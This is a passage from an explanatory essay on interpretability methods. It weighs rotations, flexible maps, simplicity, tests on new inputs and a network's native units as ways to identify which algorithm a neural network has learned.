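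With rotations, the algorithm each network had learned scored about 100% from the second layer, while the rival scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With flexible maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both networks, so the learned algorithm could be identified here only with rotations.

Rotations can also mislead. Their accuracy on the Pythia models was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that a rotation can supply part of the answer. Both orders of addition in the copying network also pass a test that uses rotations, as does the misleading direction between D and E. Researchers who consider only linear maps can't find out whether a network stores something nonlinearly. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A rotation can isolate the plane that contains a circle, but the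 "onion" representations in small networks show that other arrangements are possible. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards linearity, but that they can't formally justify the preference.

A preference for maps with short descriptions would rule out the lookup table for the two-input network, which needed 12 entries for four inputs and would need 999,000 for 1,000 inputs. How complex a map must be to work may also be informative. In the largest Pythia model, only the more complex maps worked at the start of training, but one or two layers were enough by the end, and a rotation was almost enough.

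It is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. If a rotation scores 90% and a two-layer map scores 100%, the theory of causal abstraction doesn't determine which is better. Researchers had the same argument about how complicated a probe should be, and Sutter and colleagues observe that they never settled it. Simplicity also can't decide between equally simple explanations, as with units A and B. Méloux's team still had many incompatible circuits after keeping only those that were both faithful and minimal.

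Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on prediction suggests testing whether a map works on new inputs, and one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this test. In the main experiment with names, the training and test sentences differed, but the same names could appear in both. When the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, the researchers could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained model. In the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100% and the rotation did reasonably well.

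The test inputs have to differ from the familiar ones in some way that a memorised map can't handle, as new names and currencies do. New examples of a familiar kind are not enough, because the flexible maps that failed to distinguish the two trained-in algorithms scored well on inputs that weren't used to fit them. So far, the experiment with new names shows only that such a test can separate a trained model from an untrained one, not that a wrong algorithm would fail in a model that has learned the task by another method.

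**Units native to the network.** Geiger and colleagues expect an explanation to predict well if it uses the same representations as the network. The most direct version of this idea would allow only the network's own units. Researchers have mostly avoided it because a unit can respond to several unrelated things, and many have used sparse autoencoders to find cleaner features instead. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders may often be unnecessary. They studied the units in a language model's MLP layers, the parts built like the simple networks described earlier. These units gave as sparse a description as the features from sparse autoencoders, and they used the units to trace circuits directly.

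Restricting swaps to native units would remove some of the false successes. Neither D nor E passes a swap test on its own, because D has no effect and E never varies. In the copying network, both orders of addition still pass when we swap whole units. But the two units in each swap hold two separate numbers, so anyone who inspects them can see that the network hasn't added anything yet. The rotated version hides this, because the chosen direction contains only the sum.

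Requiring explanations to use a network's native units rules out real mechanisms that don't correspond to those units. In Geiger's experiment with two pairs, this requirement would have ruled out the comparisons found by rotation. Sparsity doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, since a network can contain two short pathways that do the same job.
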